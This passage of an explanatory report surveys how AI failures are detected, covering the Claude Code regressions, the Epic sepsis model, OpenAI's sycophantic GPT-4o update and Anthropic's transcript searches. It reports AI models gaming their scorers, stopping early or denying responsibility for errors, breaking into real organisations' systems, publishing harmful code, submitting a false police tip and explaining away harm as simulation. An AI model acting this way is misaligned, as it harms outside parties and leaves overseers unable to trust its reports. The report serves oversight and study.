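### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic then said it would build more sensitive evaluations. Six months later, Claude Code users began complaining again, and again neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's own use of the tool reproduced the problem at first. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product.

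On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. Users had complained of delays so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits, and the company judged the loss acceptable. Because the tests had detected the loss, this was not a silent failure in Bajaj's sense. Users disagreed with the decision, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April.

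The change of 26 March had a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation for use in later turns. To make returning to an old session cheaper, Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once if the session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. Claude went on editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive.

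The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, tests of its individual parts and of the whole product, and use by Anthropic's own staff. All of these can miss a fault that appears only after an hour's pause. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Staff were therefore often testing a slightly different product from the one customers had. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

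On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the instructions removed. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The instruction applied to every Claude Code user, so dilution was not the difficulty. If the 3% means three points off a pass rate of 80%, the formula above gives about 2,800 graded tasks for each version to detect the drop, and they must be tasks that short answers make worse.

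At least one customer had measured the change independently. Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip maker AMD, published an analysis of her team's stored sessions on 2 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that it covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as opening or changing a file. According to the French article *La directrice de l'IA d'AMD critique vivement Claude Code d'Anthropic*, Claude itself produced the analysis. The model read 6.6 files for each one it edited in January and February, and 2.0 in March. A script that searched for phrases in which the model tried to stop early or deny responsibility for an error found none before 8 March and 173 in the next 17 days.

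Laurenzo connected the decline with a February change that hid the model's reasoning, as TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports. Anthropic blamed other changes. The script's first hits came four days after the lower effort setting took effect and 18 days before the bug that erased reasoning. This timing fits Anthropic's first cause fairly well and rules out its second for most of March. One team's files can't establish the cause, because the number of files read per edit would also fall if the team had moved to simpler tasks. But a program can calculate that number without anyone judging the code, and Anthropic, with far more sessions, could probably have tracked it too.

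A company whose monitors look normal may sincerely tell its customers that nothing is wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that some Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospital patients harmed by a silent failure may not know that an AI system was involved. The American medical records software company Epic Systems supplies a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. The first version, used in hundreds of US hospitals, recalculated a score every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold. The scores appeared on time and the alerts went out, so the software seemed to be working.

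In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of that version on 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, only about 12% of which involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could help most.

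Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the condition than to a random patient who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that test by predicting what doctors have already recognised. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis and its timing.

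A year earlier, nurses at Michigan had reported a different problem, which was that there were too many alerts. In response, the university paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later found that the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% in the three weeks before the first Covid-19 case to 21% in the three weeks after. The total number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The study did not test whether the alerts were correct. Nurses can easily notice when there are too many alerts, but they have little reason to notice a missing one. A doctor who diagnoses sepsis treats the patient and seldom goes back to look up the score.

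Later checks of the first version found similar weaknesses. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a 2024 study of two county emergency departments, concluded that random alerts would have done about as well on some measures. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reported that the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple conditions were more common. A good average across many hospitals could therefore hide poor results at those with the sickest patients.

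Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and it is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four US health systems. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But performance still varied between sites. To catch 60% of cases, one hospital needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients without knowing it. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

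The choice of measure can still hide a problem in the new version. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested it on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. When they counted only the highest score for each stay, they got an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. They argue that the first method overstates the model's performance, partly because patients without sepsis usually go home within hours and have little time to set off a false alert.

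Some of the weakness may come from using the general version of the model. The four health systems in the larger study had all adjusted it to their own patients, and its AUC for individual scores was 0.75 to 0.85 for predicting sepsis in the next 12 hours. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, so an early false alert could silence a later correct one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

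### Steady accuracy and shrinking variety

A measure can also be correct and still miss a failure. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a recommendation system whose accuracy measures stayed good while it showed people more and more of the same content. The measures scored each recommendation separately, and each one was a reasonable guess at what the user would click. Sessions became shorter and more users stopped scrolling, but the share of items they clicked did not change. The team confirmed the problem one to two weeks later, when someone counted how many different creators appeared in each session.

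Pandey also simulated such a collapse over five weeks, with 100 outputs a week. The study is often summarised by its accuracy figures of 0.86 to 0.88, but Pandey set these in advance to imitate what happens in practice, so they illustrate the failure and are not evidence that accuracy stays flat. Bajaj nevertheless presents them as empirical data. The two papers are not fully independent, since Pandey labelled a sample of incidents for Bajaj. Pandey's simulation does test the measures of variety.

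| Week | Categories in use | Accuracy (set in advance) | Entropy, as Pandey calculates it | Entropy against the original 20 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.900 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.973 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.867 | 0.32 |

Entropy measures how evenly the outputs are spread over the categories, from 0 if all fall into one to 1 if the spread is perfectly even. Pandey recommends it as an early warning, but a team using Pandey's formula could miss the very failure it was monitoring for. In week 4, with 12 of the 20 categories gone, entropy was higher than in the healthy first week. The formula compares the spread with the most even one possible for the categories still in use, so eight categories with equal shares score the same as 20 equal ones. The last column rescales Pandey's figures to the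 original 20 categories and shows the collapse from week 3 onwards. A plain count of the categories would show it too.

Several of Pandey's other examples involve two teams with separate measurements. In one, a service that supplied customer profiles began to time out, and the system filled the gaps with old or default values. The logs recorded no failures, but the system approved some requests it should have refused. Comparing the service's delays with the decisions that followed would have revealed the problem, but typically one group watches the delays and another the decisions. Pandey doesn't name the companies or publish their data, so readers can't check these accounts, though the faults they describe are ordinary and plausible.

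### What would have caught each case

Most of these failures were incidental in Bajaj's sense, and the check that would have shown them is usually simple.

| Failure | Check that would probably have shown it |
|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Count the ordinary requests that reach the servers for long inputs |
| Corrupted text | Count Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions |
| Compiler bug | Run the same prompts on different hardware under real load and compare the answers |
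| Lower reasoning effort | Give the new setting to a small share of users first and compare their ratings |
| Erased reasoning | Resume a session after an hour's pause, take several more turns and inspect what the model receives |
| Limit on answer length | Run a broad evaluation with and without the new instruction |
| Epic sepsis model | Compare past scores with later diagnoses at each hospital before staff rely on the alerts |
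| Repetitive recommendations | Count the different categories or creators in each session |

Counting misrouted requests requires no grader. Almost no requests should be misrouted, so even 0.8% would have stood out on the first day, while the graded comparison over all traffic needed nearly two million answers. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

Anthropic also tried automated code review on the changes behind the erased reasoning. Given all the relevant code, its model Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not, but Opus 4.7 was released three weeks after the bug was introduced. The company's other remedies depend less on a better reviewer. More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as customers, and it will gradually roll out changes that might reduce quality.

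The hospitals already held the diagnoses they needed to check the sepsis model. Diagnoses come too late for this check to warn anyone about today's patient, but it can show within a few months whether the alerts are worth having. The Boston hospitals did this safely by running the new version in the background without showing staff its scores.

The compiler bug would have been the hardest to catch. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and settings, and it could vanish when engineers looked for it with their usual tools. Comparing answers across hardware would also have raised false alarms, because a language model can give two different good answers to the same question. Comparing the calculated probabilities, which should agree closely on every type of server, could have caught the bug, but only if the company ran the comparison under the same load as real traffic.

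## Internal testing, staff concerns and reviews of past records

Monitors measure a system while customers use it. An organisation can also look for failures before release or long afterwards, and its staff can raise concerns. These methods are slower than an automated alarm, but people can direct them at faults that no monitor measures.

### The checks before and after release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran at the time on each new version of ChatGPT's model. The first were evaluations on tasks such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Staff can give the old and new versions the same tasks, so they can easily spot a loss of quality if the tasks cover it.

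At OpenAI, experienced designers who know how the company wants the model to behave also talk to it at length, which staff call a "vibe check". They can notice a fault that nobody has written a test for, such as an odd tone, but they can't tell how often it occurs.

Some evaluations are "blocking", meaning that a bad result stops the launch. In early 2025, most of OpenAI's blocking evaluations tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model. The company also tested for deception and invented facts, but mainly to track its progress.

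In red teaming, testers deliberately try to provoke failures. OpenAI uses its own staff and outsiders for this, on its most capable models and on risky new products. Testers sometimes find things they were not looking for. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes an example from 2024. Outsiders with early access to a new voice for ChatGPT began thanking the chatbot more often, and at the end some told it "I'll miss you". The voice feature led OpenAI to run its first study of how the chatbot affected users' emotional wellbeing. With the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst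 mental and social outcomes on average. This could also be because people who are struggling use it more.

The next tests involve real users. In an A/B test, a company gives the new version to a small group and compares the results with those of people who still have the old one. A canary release is similar, but it is used to check whether anything breaks rather than which version does better. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much people used each version.

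Staff also use the product in their own work, which engineers call "dogfooding". This catches faults that appear in ordinary office use, but employees of an AI company are mostly adults with technical jobs, who are unlikely to use a chatbot the way a lonely teenager does late at night. Staff may also have a different version of the product from the one the public uses, as with Claude Code in spring 2026.

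Organisations can also find incidents by searching stored transcripts. These searches can reveal failures that happened months earlier, including kinds that nobody had thought to test for.

### What a clean test result rules out

Suppose that a system fails in a share p of its uses, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance that n tests in a row all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). The question is how large p can be before a clean run becomes implausible. If "implausible" means a chance below 5%, the limit is where

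e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n tests with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at one million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

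Tests that find no failures give an upper limit on the failure rate, and the true rate may be zero. But a company that wants to promise no more than one failure a day across a million daily uses needs three million clean tests, equal to three days of customer use.

A canary release gives a larger sample by sending a small share of real uses to the new version. If that share is 1% of a million daily uses, a day with no failures among those 10,000 uses lowers the upper limit to 300 failures a day across all million. But someone has to recognise any failure among the 10,000 answers. If graders notice only half of all failures, the limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n, where n is the number of uses checked.

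The rule also applies only if the tests resemble real use. Red teamers deliberately choose the hardest cases, so their results show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. Tests with short questions reveal little about long conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in August 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

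### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of other goals. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

Part of the cause was in the training. OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, "reward signals" score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early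 assessment was that the new signal, combined with other changes, had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company assessed it separately.

Engineers had made many versions of the update, picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. The version staff called HH did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

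Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then said that HH felt off. According to the investigation, it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how specific the team's warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles discourage it and its competitor Anthropic had built such an evaluation in 2022.

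OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff monitored usage and feedback for two days, and much of the feedback was angry. Late on Sunday they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the worst of the behaviour. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

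The previous version, GG, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The A/B test probably compared HH with GG, so it could have shown at most how much worse HH was than a model that already had the fault.

### Why the testers' doubt lost

OpenAI's managers had to decide whether to trust good metrics or what the company later called the "subjective flags" of a few experts. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, explains that such concerns are hard to act on because strange models are common during development, it is difficult to tell exactly what is wrong with one, and a company may check hundreds of signals before a release and find that nearly all look fine.

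Suppose, as an invented example, that one update in 20 has a serious fault in its behaviour, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, 50 are faulty and 950 are sound, so testers feel uneasy about 40 faulty ones and 285 sound ones. Only 12% of their worries concern a real fault. A manager who always overrules these worries will be right about seven times out of eight and will probably come to think of the testers as fussy, even though they felt uneasy about most of the faulty updates.

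But being right most of the time is the wrong goal if one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. With these figures, holding back an update is worthwhile if a faulty release does more than about seven times as much harm as a needless delay (285 ÷ 40). Delaying a personality update for a week does little harm, and the faulty release went to hundreds of millions of people.

Good A/B results make a fault less likely only if the measure tends to look worse when the fault is present. People like flattery, so a flattering model gets ratings at least as good as those of an honest one. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to judge it in the A/B test, so the test was poorly suited to revealing what the training had got wrong. Its good results gave managers almost no evidence about whether the model was too flattering.

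OpenAI also had a commercial reason to favour the numbers, because by April 2025 it had come to treat the share of users who came back daily or weekly as an important measure of success.

In May 2025 OpenAI said it would treat invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, and would act on indirect measurements or testers' judgement even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add evaluations for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some updates early. The new evaluations should catch sycophancy if it comes back. Allowing human judgement to stop a launch matters more for the next fault, which will probably be one that nobody has measured. The commercial pressure remained. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

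Reviewers can also wrongly dismiss problems that automated checks have found. Anthropic trains its models on many automatically scored practice tasks, some of which are faulty and let a model earn a high score by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated checks flagged such tasks, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company was producing new tasks faster than it could vet them. In April 2026 it froze all changes for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the sets of tasks then in use.

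In February 2026, Anthropic did act on an odd observation by its staff. They noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes addressed to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. Together with other signs, this suggested that the model was learning to get high scores from its scoring system instead of doing the work. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier point. The decision was probably easier than OpenAI's because it set training back only three days and no customer was waiting for the result.

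### Anthropic's search of July 2026

Records that nobody has opened can contain serious incidents. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In these evaluations a model must break into a made-up organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text, normally without internet access.

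Staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which the model could have reached the internet. They stopped all cybersecurity evaluations on the first day, and by the second day they had identified three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations the following Monday, except one it could not reach at first, and published its findings on 30 July.

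Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran these tests, the machines were unintentionally connected to the internet, while the models were told there was no connection. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Another published harmful code that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. A third got into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

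Anthropic did not learn of the incident through any of the other detection channels. The first two organisations it contacted had not noticed anything. The public software library that hosted the harmful code had automatically removed it after about an hour, but the removal did not alert Anthropic to the test.

The earliest case went undetected for three to four months, and only about one day of that was spent searching. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had only checked a sample of transcripts afterwards. Only six of the 141,006 runs contained an intrusion, so a sample could easily miss all of them. The company has not said how large its samples were. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including at least one of the six, a 10% sample a 47% chance, and a 50% sample a 98% chance.

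### The wider searches

The July search missed a case because the AI agent used to find relevant transcripts overlooked some of them. Staff found these in August while gathering records for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The overlooked transcripts included a fourth intrusion, in January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from training and from many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. At two minutes each, people would have needed about 307,000 hours, or roughly 150 years of full-time work, and the runs with intrusions had each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The search found the four known incidents again and no others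 as severe.

Checking that a search finds the known cases again is sensible, but four cases is a small sample. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). All four also came from tests built by the same partner, and staff knew about them when they designed the search. The result makes a large number of undiscovered intrusions unlikely but doesn't exclude one or two.

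Few organisations could afford such a search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that legal duties to report an incident begin when a company knows of it, so the cost of searching also affects which incidents must be reported. This gives companies an incentive not to search their records.

Stored transcripts also let Anthropic correct its first diagnosis. In July it had described the incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It later reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5, which had published the harmful code, still went ahead in most cases when the evidence pointed more clearly to a real target, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless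 and had interpreted evidence in a biased way, and that it had relied too heavily on the models' own explanations.

Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on the old records. Those that read a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they treated the claim that nothing was real as true. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

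Testing before release had not revealed any of this, because Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The rule of three does not help here, because clean tests do not show what happens in situations they left out.

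### When the test causes the incident

Testing is supposed to happen before a system can hurt anyone, but the July intrusions harmed organisations that had nothing to do with Anthropic. In a much smaller case on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form about unsolved murders on a Philadelphia police site, writing that it might have information about a case. Its task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or giving personal information, but did not mention submitting forms.

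Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police on 7 October. The department had not known about the tip, according to KSAT's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Officers then checked the site's records and found that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded. The department still called the delay unacceptable.

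Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* explains that the company discovered the attempts through a review of transcripts that began in July. The original July search would have missed them because staff were then looking for models that had reached the internet from tests meant to be sealed, and this model was supposed to be online. A search of past records mostly finds the kinds of incident that staff are looking for. OpenAI had the same difficulty in early 2025, when its investigations team searched ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for users in psychological distress.

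Other testers have had similar incidents. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model tried to attack a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The attack failed. After an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) said at the end of August that it had no evidence of any agent breaking into other people's systems.

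Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test, ends the run and alerts a person. It also asks its testing partners to check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved, because a model that can't complete a task often looks for a way around it. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") rather than as descriptions ("you have no internet access"), which may turn out to be false. A search of Anthropic's recent internal evaluations also found several faulty set-ups that models had used without getting into any outside system. Without the search, the company might have learned of these near misses only after someone was harmed. In October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

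When a competitor discloses a failure, any organisation can search its own records for the same failure within days, as Anthropic did in July. Other hospitals, for instance, could have checked their records once the Michigan study of the sepsis model came out. This is much easier than looking for failures in general, because the published account already describes the failure. It only works if the records still exist. Test transcripts are simpler to keep and search than customers' conversations, which raise the privacy problems that slowed Anthropic's engineers in 2025.

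### Staff who raise concerns

Employees sometimes identify a danger years before it becomes an incident. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who did policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. Staff then debated Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to offer chatbot friends. Some thought this too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they want. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

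Krueger later said the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Yet in March 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, OpenAI was still not searching conversations for signs of self-harm. A company can deal with a concern about one app, as happened here, and then fail to raise it again when a much bigger product has the same weakness.

Staff also learn relevant information outside work. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave an internal talk about making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable people. Afterwards colleagues wrote to him or approached him at lunch, and some described the difficult experiences of relatives and friends. They could presumably have done so earlier, but the talk showed them that he was interested in hearing about it.

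Employees find it harder to speak up when their report may embarrass their employer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, gives some employees of AI developers legal protection when they do. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on "large" ones, with revenue above $500 million a year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains two separate provisions for staff.

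| | Anonymous internal channel | Ban on retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Companies it binds | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Who can rely on it | "Covered" employees, whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents | The same |
| What the report must concern | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act's transparency rules | The same |
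| How sure the employee must be | Belief in good faith | Reasonable cause to believe it |
| Who receives the report | The company | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate |
| What the company must do | Update the reporter every month and inform its officers and directors every quarter | Refrain from punishing the employee or from using contracts to prevent such reports |

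A report does not have to go to any officer or director accused in it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report. The channel helps detect incidents because someone must respond to each report. An employee who hears nothing for a month knows that the company is breaking the law and can take the matter outside the company.

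SB 53 has significant gaps. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, points out that employees who use the anonymous channel in good faith, but without reasonable cause, have no claim under this part of the Act if the company identifies and punishes them. The law doesn't protect contractors, whom AI companies often hire for red teaming. It doesn't protect outside evaluators either, so an employee of Irregular who had noticed the open internet connection could not have relied on it. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* notes that a panel convened by the state's governor had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties.

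The threshold is also very high. A "catastrophic risk" means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. California's general labour law protects employees outside the covered group, but only if they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue, though an employee can also sue for damages. In January 2026 LawAI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known companies that met the definition of a frontier developer, and OpenAI as the only large one.

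Most staff warnings about AI systems fall outside these rules. The testers who thought HH felt off were not describing a risk of 50 deaths or, as far as anyone knew, a breach of the law. SB 53 also doesn't cover a nurse or call-centre worker who suspects that an AI tool is giving wrong answers, since hospitals and airlines don't train models of that size. For these employees, it matters more that their employer has named someone to receive such reports who has the authority to stop a launch or switch off a tool while somebody checks.

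## Reports from users, affected third parties and outside researchers

People outside an organisation often run into a failure before its staff do, but they can't see its logs and rarely know which team runs the system, so many of their reports are incomplete or go to the wrong place. Users, people affected by a system they don't use, and researchers who look for flaws each have different difficulties.

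### Who reports, and to whom

Users have an account and can usually complain inside the product, for example with a thumbs-down button. This is quick and may attach the conversation, so staff can read what the model wrote, but it seldom explains what was wrong. Customers who email support describe the problem at length but tend to leave out the date, the product version and the exact words of the answer. Ratings normally go to the product team and emails to customer service, so each group may have half of the evidence about the same fault and treat it as isolated cases.

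Affected third parties include a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, a job applicant rejected by screening software and a company whose servers an AI agent breaks into. They have no user account or report button, so their complaints go to the police, a lawyer, a company's general phone line or social media. They can describe the damage but often not the cause, and they may not know that an AI system was involved. The responsible organisation may never receive their complaints, or may not recognise that they concern its own system.

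Researchers usually send the most complete reports, because they describe a flaw and the steps that reproduce it. In return they want a reply, public credit, sometimes a payment, and a promise that the company won't sue them or close their account for testing its product. Some never send a report because they expect legal trouble. The reports that do arrive normally go to the security team, which knows how to handle software vulnerabilities but may not see a model's bad answers as its responsibility.

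### Testing whether complaints have really risen

Suppose a company receives an average of 400 reports a day about its chatbot. The count varies even when nothing has changed. If people report independently of each other, the typical chance variation (the standard deviation) is the square root of the average, here 20, so about 95% of days fall between 360 and 440.

Now suppose a fault appears and one affected user in 500 reports it. The number of extra reports is N × r, where N is the number of people affected each day and r is the share who report. What matters is how large this is compared with the chance variation, √B, where B is the normal number of reports:

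excess = N × r ÷ √B

| What the company counts | People affected | Normal reports a day | Chance variation | Extra reports | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 8,000 | 400 | 20 | 16 | 0.8 |
| All reports | 160,000 | 400 | 20 | 320 | 16 |
| One segment | 8,000 | 20 | 4.5 | 16 | 3.6 |

A day with 416 reports looks normal, while a day with 720 would stand out on a chart. If the company investigates only when reports are at least 3 standard deviations above the average, which happens by chance about once every two years, a fault has to affect 30,000 people a day to trigger an investigation.

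The 16 extra reports do stand out if they all come from a segment that normally sends 20 a day, such as the users of one version of the phone app. To see this, the company needs to record the app version with each report. Monitoring segments separately also produces some false alarms. A segment that averages 20 reports a day will reach 36 by chance about once in 1,250 days, so a company with 20 such segments can expect one such false alarm about every two months.

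Waiting also makes a fault easier to detect. If it keeps adding 16 reports a day, the excess over d days is 0.8 × √d standard deviations, which reaches 3 after about two weeks. In August 2025, Anthropic could not at first tell complaints about Claude from the normal variation in feedback.

The square-root rule underestimates the variation in complaints because people don't complain independently. One angry post can prompt hundreds of complaints within an hour, and weekends are usually quieter. A company should therefore estimate the variation from its own past counts and compare Mondays with other Mondays. If the true variation is 40 instead of 20, the smallest fault it can notice in a day doubles to 60,000 people.

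Complaints can also rise when harm does not. Medicine regulators, who also rely on voluntary reports, have long dealt with this. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that reports to the European Medicines Agency's database have increased. The growth seems to come mainly from non-serious reports by people outside the health professions, after a change in the law that took effect in 2012. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, which covers 20,854 German reports, adds that media attention and a drug's newness to the market can also affect the number of reports. It concludes that nobody can work out how much each influence contributes.

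An AI company could cause a similar rise in reports by moving its thumbs-down button to a more visible place or launching a new model that many people try at once. Dividing the number of reports by the number of conversations corrects for extra use. Staff can then read a sample of the new reports to see whether they describe the same fault. Where users have attached their conversations, engineers can also put the same questions to the previous version of the model and compare the answers to see whether the model's behaviour has changed.

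### How much goes unreported

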